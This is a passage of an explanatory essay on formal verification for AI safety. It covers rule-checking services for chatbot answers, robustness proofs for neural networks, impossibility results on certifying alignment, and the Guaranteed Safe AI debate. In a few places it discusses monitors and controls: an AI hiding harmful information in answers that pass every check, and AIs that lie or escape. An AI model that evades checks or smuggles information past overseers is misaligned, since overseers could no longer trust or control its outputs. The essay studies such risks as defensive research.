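The rounding rule is flawed as written because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. If the source figure is 5.7 and the rule allows whole numbers, a model that wrote 6.4 would also get the mark, since both round to 6. The program should accept only the rounded source figure. The program also does not check the rest of the sentence, so a correctly tagged 5.69% would pass even in a sentence about Indonesia. Nor does it check the word "projected", which the model uses to describe the growth in Solatorio's example.

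Solatorio does not report how often models include the tags. An untagged number appears without a mark. The method does not yet cover ratios or averages that a model calculates from several figures.

### Answers checked against written rules

Company policies are another promising case, because many of their rules already have an if-then form. Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that compares a chatbot's answers with such rules. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain it with an invented policy for a park:

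- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Seniors get 40% off, but anyone who uses a discount pays a $10 fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half the price with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value. Using credits caps the discount at 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to what the visitor spends.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot says no. The service has already used language models to translate the policy into logical rules, which experts can review. Three models then separately translate the question and answer into facts and a conclusion. By default, the service continues only if a solver confirms that all three translations agree. The solver then looks for a case in which the rules and facts are true but the conclusion is false.

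Without credits, the visit costs (37.50 × 0.60 + 10) × 1.10 = $35.75, which is too much. With credits, admission rises to 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125, but the visitor can cover $15 of it with credits that cost $9. The remaining $23.125 in cash brings the total to $32.125, or $35.34 with tax. The chatbot's answer therefore does not follow from the policy, although Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged it valid.

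An and colleagues tested the service on 1,689 statements, of which 1,131 were valid, and compared it with language models acting as judges.

| Method | Approved | Wrong approvals | Valid statements approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 179 | 10 | 14.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 435 | 35 | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 671 | 49 | 55.0% |

The service's reported soundness is 99.4%, but this measure is one minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions, here 10 out of 1,689. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%. A user who sees an approval will care more that 10 of the 179 approvals, or 5.6%, were wrong. Claude with extended thinking was wrong in 7.3% of its approvals, a difference that could be due to chance, and it approved nearly four times as many statements. The service's clearer advantage is that it can show which rules support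 an answer, or a case in which the answer fails.

*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), Amazon's launch announcement, advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". That figure resembles the soundness rate, whereas accuracy in the ordinary sense was 42.4% on this test. All these figures come from Amazon, and nobody outside the company seems to have published a measurement of the service.

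AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives a more careful account. It explains that the solver's step is sound but the translation may contain errors, and that a "valid" verdict covers only the parts of an answer that the models translated. Suppose a student writes that they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy's vocabulary has no term for a fake note, the service may judge the statement valid. It will probably list the phrase as untranslated, so developers should check that list before relying on a verdict. The approach in *PL-Guard* (2026) also starts with a language model, which translates a policy into rules that can handle probabilities.

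Independent evidence confirms that translation is a weak point, at least for small models. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) tested three older models on translating long English sentences into logic. Only 23% of the 3,000 translations matched the reference formula, compared with 66% to 74% on three collections of simpler sentences. Current models would presumably do much better. The small models were also unreliable at checking translations. For long sentences, the best one accepted 99% of correct formulas, but also half of the formulas containing a deliberate error.

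Clark and Katz instead use a hand-built grammar of English to find the possible readings of a sentence. "Every student read a book", for example, may or may not mean that they all read the same one. A solver then checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of the readings. A reasoning program that answered only when every sentence had passed this check made no errors, but it answered only 26%, 57% and 70% of the questions in the three collections. Real policies would be harder, because the test sentences were simple and regular and the researchers had adapted their rules to each collection. The grammar also allows readings that people rarely intend, and it let "some A is not P" pass as "no A is P".

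In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a formula back into English, formalise the English again and check whether the two formulas agree. They tested this on two Texas statutes. Agreement is some evidence of a faithful translation, but both formulas can contain the same error. Clark and Katz tested a similar check with a small model, and in one collection the check accepted 78% of the formulas they had deliberately altered.

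### Errors that pass every check

If a model is consistently wrong and the retrieved documents contain the same mistake, every claim looks supported and repeated samples agree. Koomullil acknowledges that the framework cannot catch such errors, and that answers drawn from propaganda would still count as well-grounded. A matching digest doesn't reveal an error that was in the document from the start. Solatorio's method guarantees only that a number agrees with the chosen database. Adding sources may expose a contradiction, unless the sources copied from each other.

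Other claims have no obvious formal counterpart. Before anyone can check "crime has soared under this mayor", they have to decide which crimes and years to count, and which version of the statistics to use. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 121 works on formal methods and fact-checking, found none that formally specifies how to turn a statement into a checkable claim. Many automated systems give justifications for their verdicts, but the survey found no stated criterion for when a justification is correct.

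Facts alone cannot settle some claims. For example, whether a treatment is worth its side effects depends on what the patient values. A certificate can mark such a claim as unchecked, leaving the doctor and patient to judge it.

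## What can be proved about the model itself

An auditor can only measure how often the models behind Koomullil's certificates are right. A proof about the model itself would be stronger evidence, and researchers can produce such proofs for small neural networks. A network is a program, so researchers can reason about it with logic as they can about any other program. It takes a list of numbers, combines them using fixed weights called parameters, applies a simple function to the results and repeats this layer by layer.

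### Robustness around one input

Most of this work tries to prove local robustness. Image classifiers sometimes change their answer when someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. A network is robust at an input x₀ if every input within distance ε of x₀ gets the same answer. Distance usually means the largest change to any single number, so each pixel of a picture may change by up to ε. In Hoare's notation, with N for the network:

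`{every |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε} answer := N(x) {answer = N(x₀)}`

The property does not require N(x₀) to be right. A network that calls every picture a cat is robust everywhere.

A tiny network shows how such proofs work and how they fail:

`y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2)`

ReLU, the most common simple function in these networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. At the input (1, 0) the output is 2. Suppose someone wants to prove that y stays above 1.7 when each input can change by up to 0.1. The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, works out a range for each quantity in turn:

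1. x1 lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x2 in [−0.1, 0.1].
2. x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 therefore both lie in [0.8, 1.2].
3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU changes nothing.
4. The sum y lies in [1.6, 2.4].

The lower end is below 1.7, so the method cannot prove the claim, even though it is true. Neither ReLU changes its input here, so y = (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2) = 2·x1, which lies in [1.8, 2.2]. To reach 1.6, x2 would have to be 0.1 in one term and −0.1 in the other. The interval method allows this because it treats the two occurrences of x2 as independent. The result is an over-approximation, a range that contains every possible output and some impossible ones. The method therefore never misses a real violation, but it can raise false alarms.

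Better tools carry formulas in x1 and x2 from layer to layer instead of plain ranges. In the example, x2 cancels and the lower bound becomes 1.8. Where a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, these tools enclose its bent graph between two straight lines, which loses some precision.

Another remedy is to split the inputs and treat each part separately. With the range of x2 cut in half, the interval method gives a lower bound of exactly 1.7 for each half, which is just too low to prove the claim. Cutting the range into quarters raises the bound to 1.75, which proves it. Splitting soon requires a lot of computation, because halving the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour picture gives 2^3072 parts.

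Exact methods instead consider the on and off cases of each ReLU separately. Once every ReLU is assumed to be on or off, the network is a linear formula. With ε = 0.6, either ReLU in the example could be on or off, which gives four combinations, though the one with both off is impossible. With 20 undecided ReLUs, there are up to about a million combinations. Solvers can rule out many at once, but Guy Katz and others proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

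*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues) calls the exact methods complete and the bounding methods incomplete. The leading tools combine the two kinds by computing bounds and splitting only when the bounds are too loose.

### What the tools can verify

An annual competition tests these tools on the same problems. In 2025, the main track had eight teams and 16 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, there were eleven teams and 24 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the sets.

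| Network | Parameters | Property | Problems | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about the turns it recommends | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Power-grid planner | 4,000–680,000 | Its plans never exceed the grid's limits by more than a tolerance | 69 | 62 | 6 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same answer if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
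| Image classifiers (100 classes) | 2.5–3.8 million | Same answer after small changes to the pixels | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Tools now verify the collision-avoidance networks much faster than they once did. When researchers first checked these properties, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools each solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

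Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, were harder to verify than a network about 1,800 times as large. Their problem set excluded problems that a simple method could solve and most of those with known counterexamples, so the result does not show how often such networks are robust.

A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, although its two developers had written it in two months with an AI coding agent, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8. Most tools model networks using exact real numbers, but the hardware that runs the networks rounds numbers, so a proof with a very narrow margin may not apply to the network in use.

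Like Verus, the tools return a verdict without a proof that others could check. If a tool reports that a property holds, the organisers accept this unless another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported that the property held in all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner did. This may be an advance, but ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems, and nobody can recheck its transformer results from the verdicts alone. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a proof with every verdict that a property holds.

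### Why this does not carry over to language models

Dolcetti and colleagues point out that large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. That is over a thousand times as many as VGG16 has. The competition's transformers have only two or three layers. A chatbot runs its network once for every word fragment it writes and feeds each result back in, so errors in the bounds can accumulate over a long answer.

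A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how to write down the property. For the collision-avoidance system, a rule is a set of inequalities between a few numbers. A rule such as "never give harmful instructions" would need a formula that is true of exactly the harmful texts. Whether a text is harmful often depends on who reads it and what they already know, and the text does not contain this information. A formula for honesty would also need to express what the model believes, and there is no agreed way to read that from its weights. Using another model to classify texts as harmful would change the property to "the classifier never labels an output harmful", with the classifier's labels assumed to be correct.

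Of the competition's problems, the safeNLP set comes closest to testing a property of language. In one of its two applications, a chatbot must recognise when a user is asking whether it is human. An existing language model turns each sentence into an embedding of 30 numbers, which a network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies. The creators changed letters, swapped words and paraphrased each sentence in ways meant to preserve its meaning. They then drew the smallest box containing the resulting embeddings and asked whether the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

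α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A counterexample is only a point in the box, though, and there may be no sentence that corresponds to it. A proof has the opposite weakness, because a paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside the box. The proof also says nothing about the much larger model that produced the embeddings.

### Proofs based on a network's internals

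General-purpose verification tools treat a network as a large set of arithmetic operations. Understanding how the network works might lead to a much shorter proof, just as Hoare's equation for the division program removed the need to check every possible x and y. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which algorithms a network's weights carry out.

In 2024 Jason Gross and others tried to prove bounds on the errors of tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, checking every input takes about 17 million runs. Knowing that the network works by giving the most weight to the largest number makes it possible to bound the errors for whole groups of inputs instead. Gross and others found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network. The main obstacle was that small unexplained deviations added up and weakened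 the bounds.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply related ideas to GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters in its small version. They study attention heads, components that decide how much each word should draw on each of the others. A head expresses this as weights that add up to 1, and using that fact makes the bounds much tighter. Suppose three weights lie in these ranges:

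- s1 in [0.5, 0.7]
- s2 in [0.3, 0.5]
- s3 in [0.2, 0.4]

The ranges alone don't prove that s1 is the largest weight, because they allow s1 and s2 to both be 0.5. But the weights sum to 1, and s1 and s3 together make up at least 0.7, so s2 is at most 0.3. This means s1 always exceeds s2 by at least 0.2, and the same reasoning shows that it is larger than s3.

Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that attend to repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences. On the original sentences, the first head attended to the repeated name in all 60 and the second in 36. When every number representing the input could change by up to 0.0005, the method still certified the first head for all 60 sentences but the second for only one, a difference that testing single inputs would not have revealed.

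These certificates cover only very small changes. Even a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is just 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different word fragment, so the certificates do not cover replacing one word with another. For deeper layers, the main results also rely on an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. Zhang and colleagues found no violations in the 450 cases they checked, but an estimate from samples is weaker than a proof. A model may have a head that reliably attends to a repeated name and still make false statements about that person.

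### What Rice's theorem forbids

Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. More computing power does not remove this limit. A property is semantic if it depends on what a program does rather than how it is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not.

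No tool can tell, for every program, whether it ever prints "yes". Such a tool could also be used to find out whether any program P finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program. Someone could write a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then prints "yes", and use the tool to check the new program. The new program prints "yes" exactly when P finishes.

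The theorem leaves a good deal open:

- Someone may prove the property for one particular program.
- A tool may answer correctly for many programs and "don't know" for the rest.
- A tool may always answer correctly for a restricted class of programs, such as those whose loops all have a fixed limit.

### Can anyone certify alignment?

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that nobody can certify an AI system's alignment over open-ended inputs. In the paper's definitions, an alignment objective gives every system a score between 0 and 1, and a system is aligned if its score is high enough. A verification procedure takes a system and answers "aligned" or "unaligned". It can have three good qualities:

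- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it certifies every aligned system, and the certificate covers all inputs.
- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

Agarwal claims that a procedure can have any two of these but not all three. One argument is that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, even over a limited range of inputs. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, a sound and complete procedure must therefore be slow on some networks. For systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem rules out such a procedure.

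Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models are not strictly such systems, because their context and precision are finite. They have finitely many possible inputs, so an exhaustive check would eventually end. But a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 fragments.

The other argument is about limited evidence, since a fast procedure can test only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there are two systems that behave identically on all of them, although only one is aligned. In the paper's example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and answers 1 if the number is above a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if it answers 1 for at least 95% of the range, so θ must be at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values. A procedure that tests no input in that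 interval cannot tell them apart, so to be sound it must reject both. Any n test inputs leave a gap of at least 1/(n + 1) somewhere between 0 and 1.

This is a good argument against relying on tests, but it does not apply to proofs. An auditor who can read the program sees the value of θ and needs only one comparison. Bound propagation also reads the weights, and it covers infinitely many inputs at once. The argument from computational difficulty still holds, so no procedure can have all three qualities. But this is only because some networks are very hard to verify, and a given network may be easy.

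Agarwal also reports an experiment with a network of 32 ReLUs, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. Interval bounds proved this for a smaller square with 49% of the area, but failed at 64% and above. Agarwal takes the failure to confirm the argument from evidence, but the interval method also failed on the true claim y > 1.7, for reasons unrelated to a lack of tests. An exact method could easily settle this case, because each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. A program could check the corners of every piece. The claim may even be false for the whole square, since the network was right at only 95% of the points on a test grid.

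### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A more surprising result comes from Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*. They consider systems that can answer a question or abstain, and define three terms:

- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people trust the system if they assume that it is accurate.
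- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

The theorem states that an accurate system that people trust cannot have human-level reasoning. Suppose a system A judges whether programs always finish. In the simplest version, A always gives the same answer to the same question and never runs forever. The proof uses a program G that consults A about G itself:

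```
program G:
    if A(G) = "always finishes":
        loop forever
    else:
        return 0
```

If A answered that G always finishes, G would run forever and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer, so G returns 0 and finishes. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can conclude that G finishes. A can only abstain, because the answer that G does not always finish would also be false.

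The people in this argument have an advantage because they may assume that A is accurate, and their proof fails if it is not. Developers could build a new system that answers correctly for G, but someone could then write another program that consults the new system. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people reason better than machines overall. One could also write a program that takes a mathematician's prediction of whether it will finish and does the opposite.

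The result also applies to whether a program halts within a time limit. For any limit T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program with a short proof that it does not finish within T steps, but A cannot reach this answer without running for almost T steps itself. They extend the result to other semantic properties, such as whether a program ever enters a state on a list of harmful states, provided that A does not enter such states itself.

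An earlier version, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), used "safe" for accurate and "AGI" for human-level reasoning. The newer terms are less likely to mislead. The theorem shows that an accurate system must abstain on certain questions, not that a very capable system must be dangerous. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of other questions.

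### Systems designed to be provable

These impossibility results concern procedures that must work on any program or network. An engineer needs only one program that does the job, and can choose it with the proof in mind. seL4 and CompCert could be verified despite Rice's theorem because their developers wrote the code and the proof to fit together.

The same approach can help with neural networks, since one network may be harder to verify than another that computes the same function. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs could be either on or off, without changing the network's outputs. The 2026 competition included 120 problems from this project. The two best tools solved all of them, but the third-placed tool solved only 78%.

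Designers can also choose a network structure that allows fast verification. Two-level lattice networks have such a structure, and five tools solved all 32 problems about them, even though some of the networks have tens of millions of parameters. But these networks take only two numbers as input.

Another option is to train a network so that its bounds stay tight. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way to recognise ten kinds of object in small pictures. One network, trained for changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel, classified 84% of the original pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that it would classify 66% correctly after any such change. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57% of the original pictures correctly, with proofs for 35%. Ordinary classifiers get over 95% of these pictures right, so this training lowers accuracy considerably.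 A wider version of the 2/255 network was slightly more accurate, but only 60% of the pictures had proofs, and the share of checks that ran out of time rose from 7% to 14%.

This reply to the impossibility results helps with language models only if someone can build a useful one whose structure makes it practical to prove things about it. Nobody seems to have trained a general-purpose language model with such a structure. The usual training process searches for weights that produce good answers and doesn't favour weights that are easy to reason about. Even with a model designed for proof, someone would still have to state formally what to prove.

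Developers can avoid much of this by proving properties of a smaller program around the model. In the refund example, a few verified lines of code that reject any refund larger than the payment would enforce that limit regardless of the model's output, as long as every refund had to pass through that code. The code would not prevent the model from giving the customer a false reason for a late refund.

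## Guarantees about effects in the world

A limit on refunds restricts only a number that a program outputs, so a proof about the program can guarantee that it obeys the limit. Many of the harms people fear from AI happen later and outside the computer, such as when a power grid fails or a laboratory makes a dangerous virus. Proving anything about such effects requires a mathematical model of how the world responds to what the AI does.

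Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed doing this for any AI system that could cause serious harm. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which checks the AI's behaviour against the specification, assuming that the world model is right, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

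The AI itself can be a black box, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

### A heated tank

Suppose an AI controls the heater in a water tank that must never get hotter than 80 °C. Once a minute, the AI reads a thermometer and switches the heater on or off. The engineers' world model makes three assumptions:

- The thermometer is wrong by at most 1 °C.
- A minute of heating raises the temperature by at most 3 °C.
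- With the heater off, the temperature does not rise.

A small program lets the AI switch the heater on only when the thermometer shows 76 °C or less, and otherwise keeps it off. To prove that this keeps the water at or below 80 °C, suppose the water is within that limit when a minute begins. If the heater is off, the water stays within the limit. If the heater is on, the thermometer showed at most 76 °C, so the true temperature was at most 77 °C and can reach at most 80 °C. A tank that starts within the limit therefore stays within it, whatever the AI decides.

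The engineers did not need the exact temperature or heating rate. Their world model is an over-approximation, since it allows for every rise up to 3 °C without assigning probabilities to them. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both this kind of uncertainty and ordinary probabilities. They formally define a world model as a function that takes the current state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification gives each combination of an AI's decision rule and a world model a score from 0 to 1, such as the probability that the tank stays within its limit. The verifier computes or estimates this score, and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range.

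The same method can cover people. The modeller specifies a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for all of them. It is hard to make this set large enough to be realistic but small enough to be useful. For example, a car that had to be safe whatever pedestrians did might not be able to drive at all.

### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

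| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantified guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
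| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Random tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical rules with neural networks standing in for some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | Rules that AI wrote in parts and people audited | The same search, guided by the AI's internal state |
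| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want in every context | Guided search that would eventually cover every input |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

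They consider only verifier levels 8 to 10 strong enough for a high-assurance guarantee. The tank reaches level 10 for its verifier but only level 3 for its specification, which covers one limited property. Its world model is also at level 3 if experts have audited it.

Broad specifications are much harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as a starting point, that an action causes harm if it leads to a worse outcome than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. By this definition, a treatment that leaves a patient with a score of 0.6 does no harm if the default is 0.5, even if another drug would have given 0.9. The verdict depends on how someone chooses the default and scores the outcomes.

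### When the world model is only approximately right

How fast the tank heats depends on how much water it holds. If half the water drains away, the same heater could raise the temperature by 6 °C a minute, and the tank could reach 83 °C. The proof would still be valid, but one of its assumptions would be false.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this kind of error. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps is true in reality with probability of at least:

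`(1 − ε)^n`

Suppose ε is one in a million per minute. The bound is then 99.86% for a day (1,440 minutes) but only 59% for a year. To guarantee 99% for a year, the engineers would need ε below about one in 52 million. The actual probabilities may be higher than these bounds, since the tank may stay cool even when the model is wrong.

The formula treats ε as the chance of an error in a given minute if there has been none so far. If engineers know only the overall chance of an error in each minute, the safe bound is 1 − nε, or 47% for the year. Engineers have to estimate ε from experience, because the proof does not supply it. An estimate from ordinary use may be far too low if an attacker or a capable AI looks for conditions in which the model fails.

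One remedy is a runtime monitor, a program that checks what happens against what the world model allows and switches control to a simple backup system if the two don't match. For the tank, the backup would switch the heater off. Because two successive readings can each be wrong by 1 °C, the monitor must allow an apparent rise of 5 °C, so it would miss some cases of overheating in the half-empty tank. It might catch the fault while the water was still cool, or only after the temperature had passed 80 °C.

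### The case for proving everything

A year earlier, in *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had made a bolder proposal to extend Necula's proof-carrying code to machines. Chips would run only programs that came with a proof of compliance, and secure hardware would check a formal rule before a drone flew or a DNA synthesiser started. They took an example from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. They argued that provable infrastructure could stop the attack at each stage, starting with design software that would release only designs "provably safe for humans".

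Tegmark and Omohundro wanted AI to discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as ordinary code that a proof checker could handle. They did not expect anyone to verify large neural networks.

Tegmark and Omohundro called this the only path to controlling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people at most tasks. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that whatever is true in every situation satisfying a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. This theorem is different from his result about consistency. Since computers have finitely many states, they reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it.

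This is true of a finite machine that someone has described completely, but the proof may be far too long to find, so failing to find one is not evidence of a flaw. In the physical world, the absence of a proof shows only that the axioms allow a violation. Without the assumption about the thermometer, nobody could prove that the tank is safe, even if the real thermometer were perfect.

### Dickson's objections

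Later in 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that neither proposal would produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near future. His basic objection is that proofs are about symbols, and nobody has a complete set of rules for biology or human society. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not fail.

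Dickson also thinks the most worrying threats are too complex to model. To predict how a new virus would affect someone, he argues, scientists would have to simulate a whole body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Even a perfect set of rules would need data about the starting conditions. Dickson points to a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, which people still had to correct by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote and propose to infer the missing conditions from observations and allow for the uncertainty.

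Proofs can also be too large to find. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, a reader cited chip designers who needed 7.5 hours of computing to prove that a division circuit was correct. For whole chips, designers still rely heavily on simulation. Dickson accepts that AI will help find proofs, but expects it to help much less with building models and specifications. He thinks AI capable of solving those problems would arrive too late to protect anyone from the threats that come before it.

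Dickson's last objection is that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. The machine may have a manufacturing defect or a back door, and its parts may change with use. He therefore expects guarantees to cover rough approximations of a system's behaviour, over short periods, and to require repeated physical inspections.

### Feasible or important?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a recorded talk, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says he likes formal verification but thinks its supporters claim too much. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

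Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified software could replace general-purpose AI. Ordinary code will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using unverified systems. Restricting AI to answering questions would not help for long either, because a user could automate a loop that asks for the best next action and carries it out.

Nora Ammann, who worked on a British research programme based on these ideas, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In a comment on it, Hatfield-Dodds complained that supporters choose narrow, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but powerful AI in general when arguing that they are important. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He also said that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The tank suggests otherwise,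 since a monitor can detect when an assumption of the proof has become false. But needing a monitor confirms that the proof alone cannot guarantee what happens in the world.

### The replies

David Manheim accused Dickson of attacking stronger claims than Dalrymple and colleagues had made. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the British programme, pointed out that their approach requires a bound on the probability of failure, not a failure rate of zero. This is a fair defence of the 2024 paper, but a weaker one of Tegmark and Omohundro, who wrote that anyone who wants an AI that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" should run only versions that provably obey those rules.

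Ammann answers the objections about complexity and missing data by arguing that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a claim that a temperature will stay below 50 °C can be true and useful even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. She also thinks guarantees that cover a short time can be enough. An advanced controller only needs to keep the system in a state from which a simpler backup can make it safe, so the verifier may need to check just a couple of steps ahead.

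An AI could also hide harmful information in an answer that passes every check. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, a choice that conveys at most one bit of information. This may work for some calculations, but many useful tasks, such as writing a program to sort a list, have more than one right answer.

Claude Opus 5.5's results on VeriContest bear out Ammann's prediction that AI would make proofs much less work to produce. But the benchmark's programs came with specifications, so the results do not resolve Dickson's doubts about modelling the physical world.

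The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Omohundro and Ammann both accept that nobody will verify the weights of a large AI model, and want to check its outputs instead. Ammann also excludes chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended language. She recommends the approach for domains such as electricity grids and supply chains, where the science is well established and outcomes don't depend on what particular people do.

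### Is this DNA sequence harmless?

The tank meets Ammann's conditions. A few measurements are enough to build its world model, engineers can add a safety margin, and the backup is to switch the heater off. Dickson's objections about drift and physical inspection still apply, but engineers can deal with them by checking the water level and renewing the guarantee regularly.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest an AI that could verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. Dickson was therefore criticising something they had actually proposed, although elsewhere in the paper they mention a narrower goal, machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. How feasible a guarantee is depends on which question it answers:

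- Is the sequence on an approved list? Omohundro says, in a comment on Ammann's reply, that he and Tegmark had something like this in mind. A biosafety board would decide which sequences are safe, and secure hardware would prevent the machine from making any others. Software can check the list exactly, but the board's judgement is an oracle. The machine also could not make a new and useful sequence until the board had approved it.
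- Could the sequence help a virus enter a human cell? Ammann suggests modelling how each protein the virus encodes interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells. If none of them could let the virus in, it could not infect anyone. This needs only a tiny patch of cell membrane, about 100 nanometres in radius, instead of a whole body.
- Is the sequence harmless in every use? Someone could use it to make a toxin or insert it into human cells with gene-editing tools. Nobody has a world model that covers all such uses.

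Ammann's question about cell entry shows how an over-approximation can avoid much of the complexity that worries Dickson. The over-approximation would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a safety check. It must also never miss a protein that does let a virus in, which is harder to achieve. A model that was usually right about protein interactions would give an estimate, not a guarantee. Ammann acknowledges that her wider plan, which also involves preparing antibodies against possible threats, is beyond current capabilities.

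Hatfield-Dodds remarked that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. That estimate applies to proving DNA safe in every use, which Omohundro's list of approved sequences doesn't require. The list guarantees which sequences a machine will make, but people still have to judge whether those sequences could cause harm.

If a tank is warming too quickly, a monitor can correct it by switching off the heater. There is also no comparable way to stop a virus, which may already have spread by the time anyone notices that the model was wrong.

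### What the Safeguarded AI programme changed

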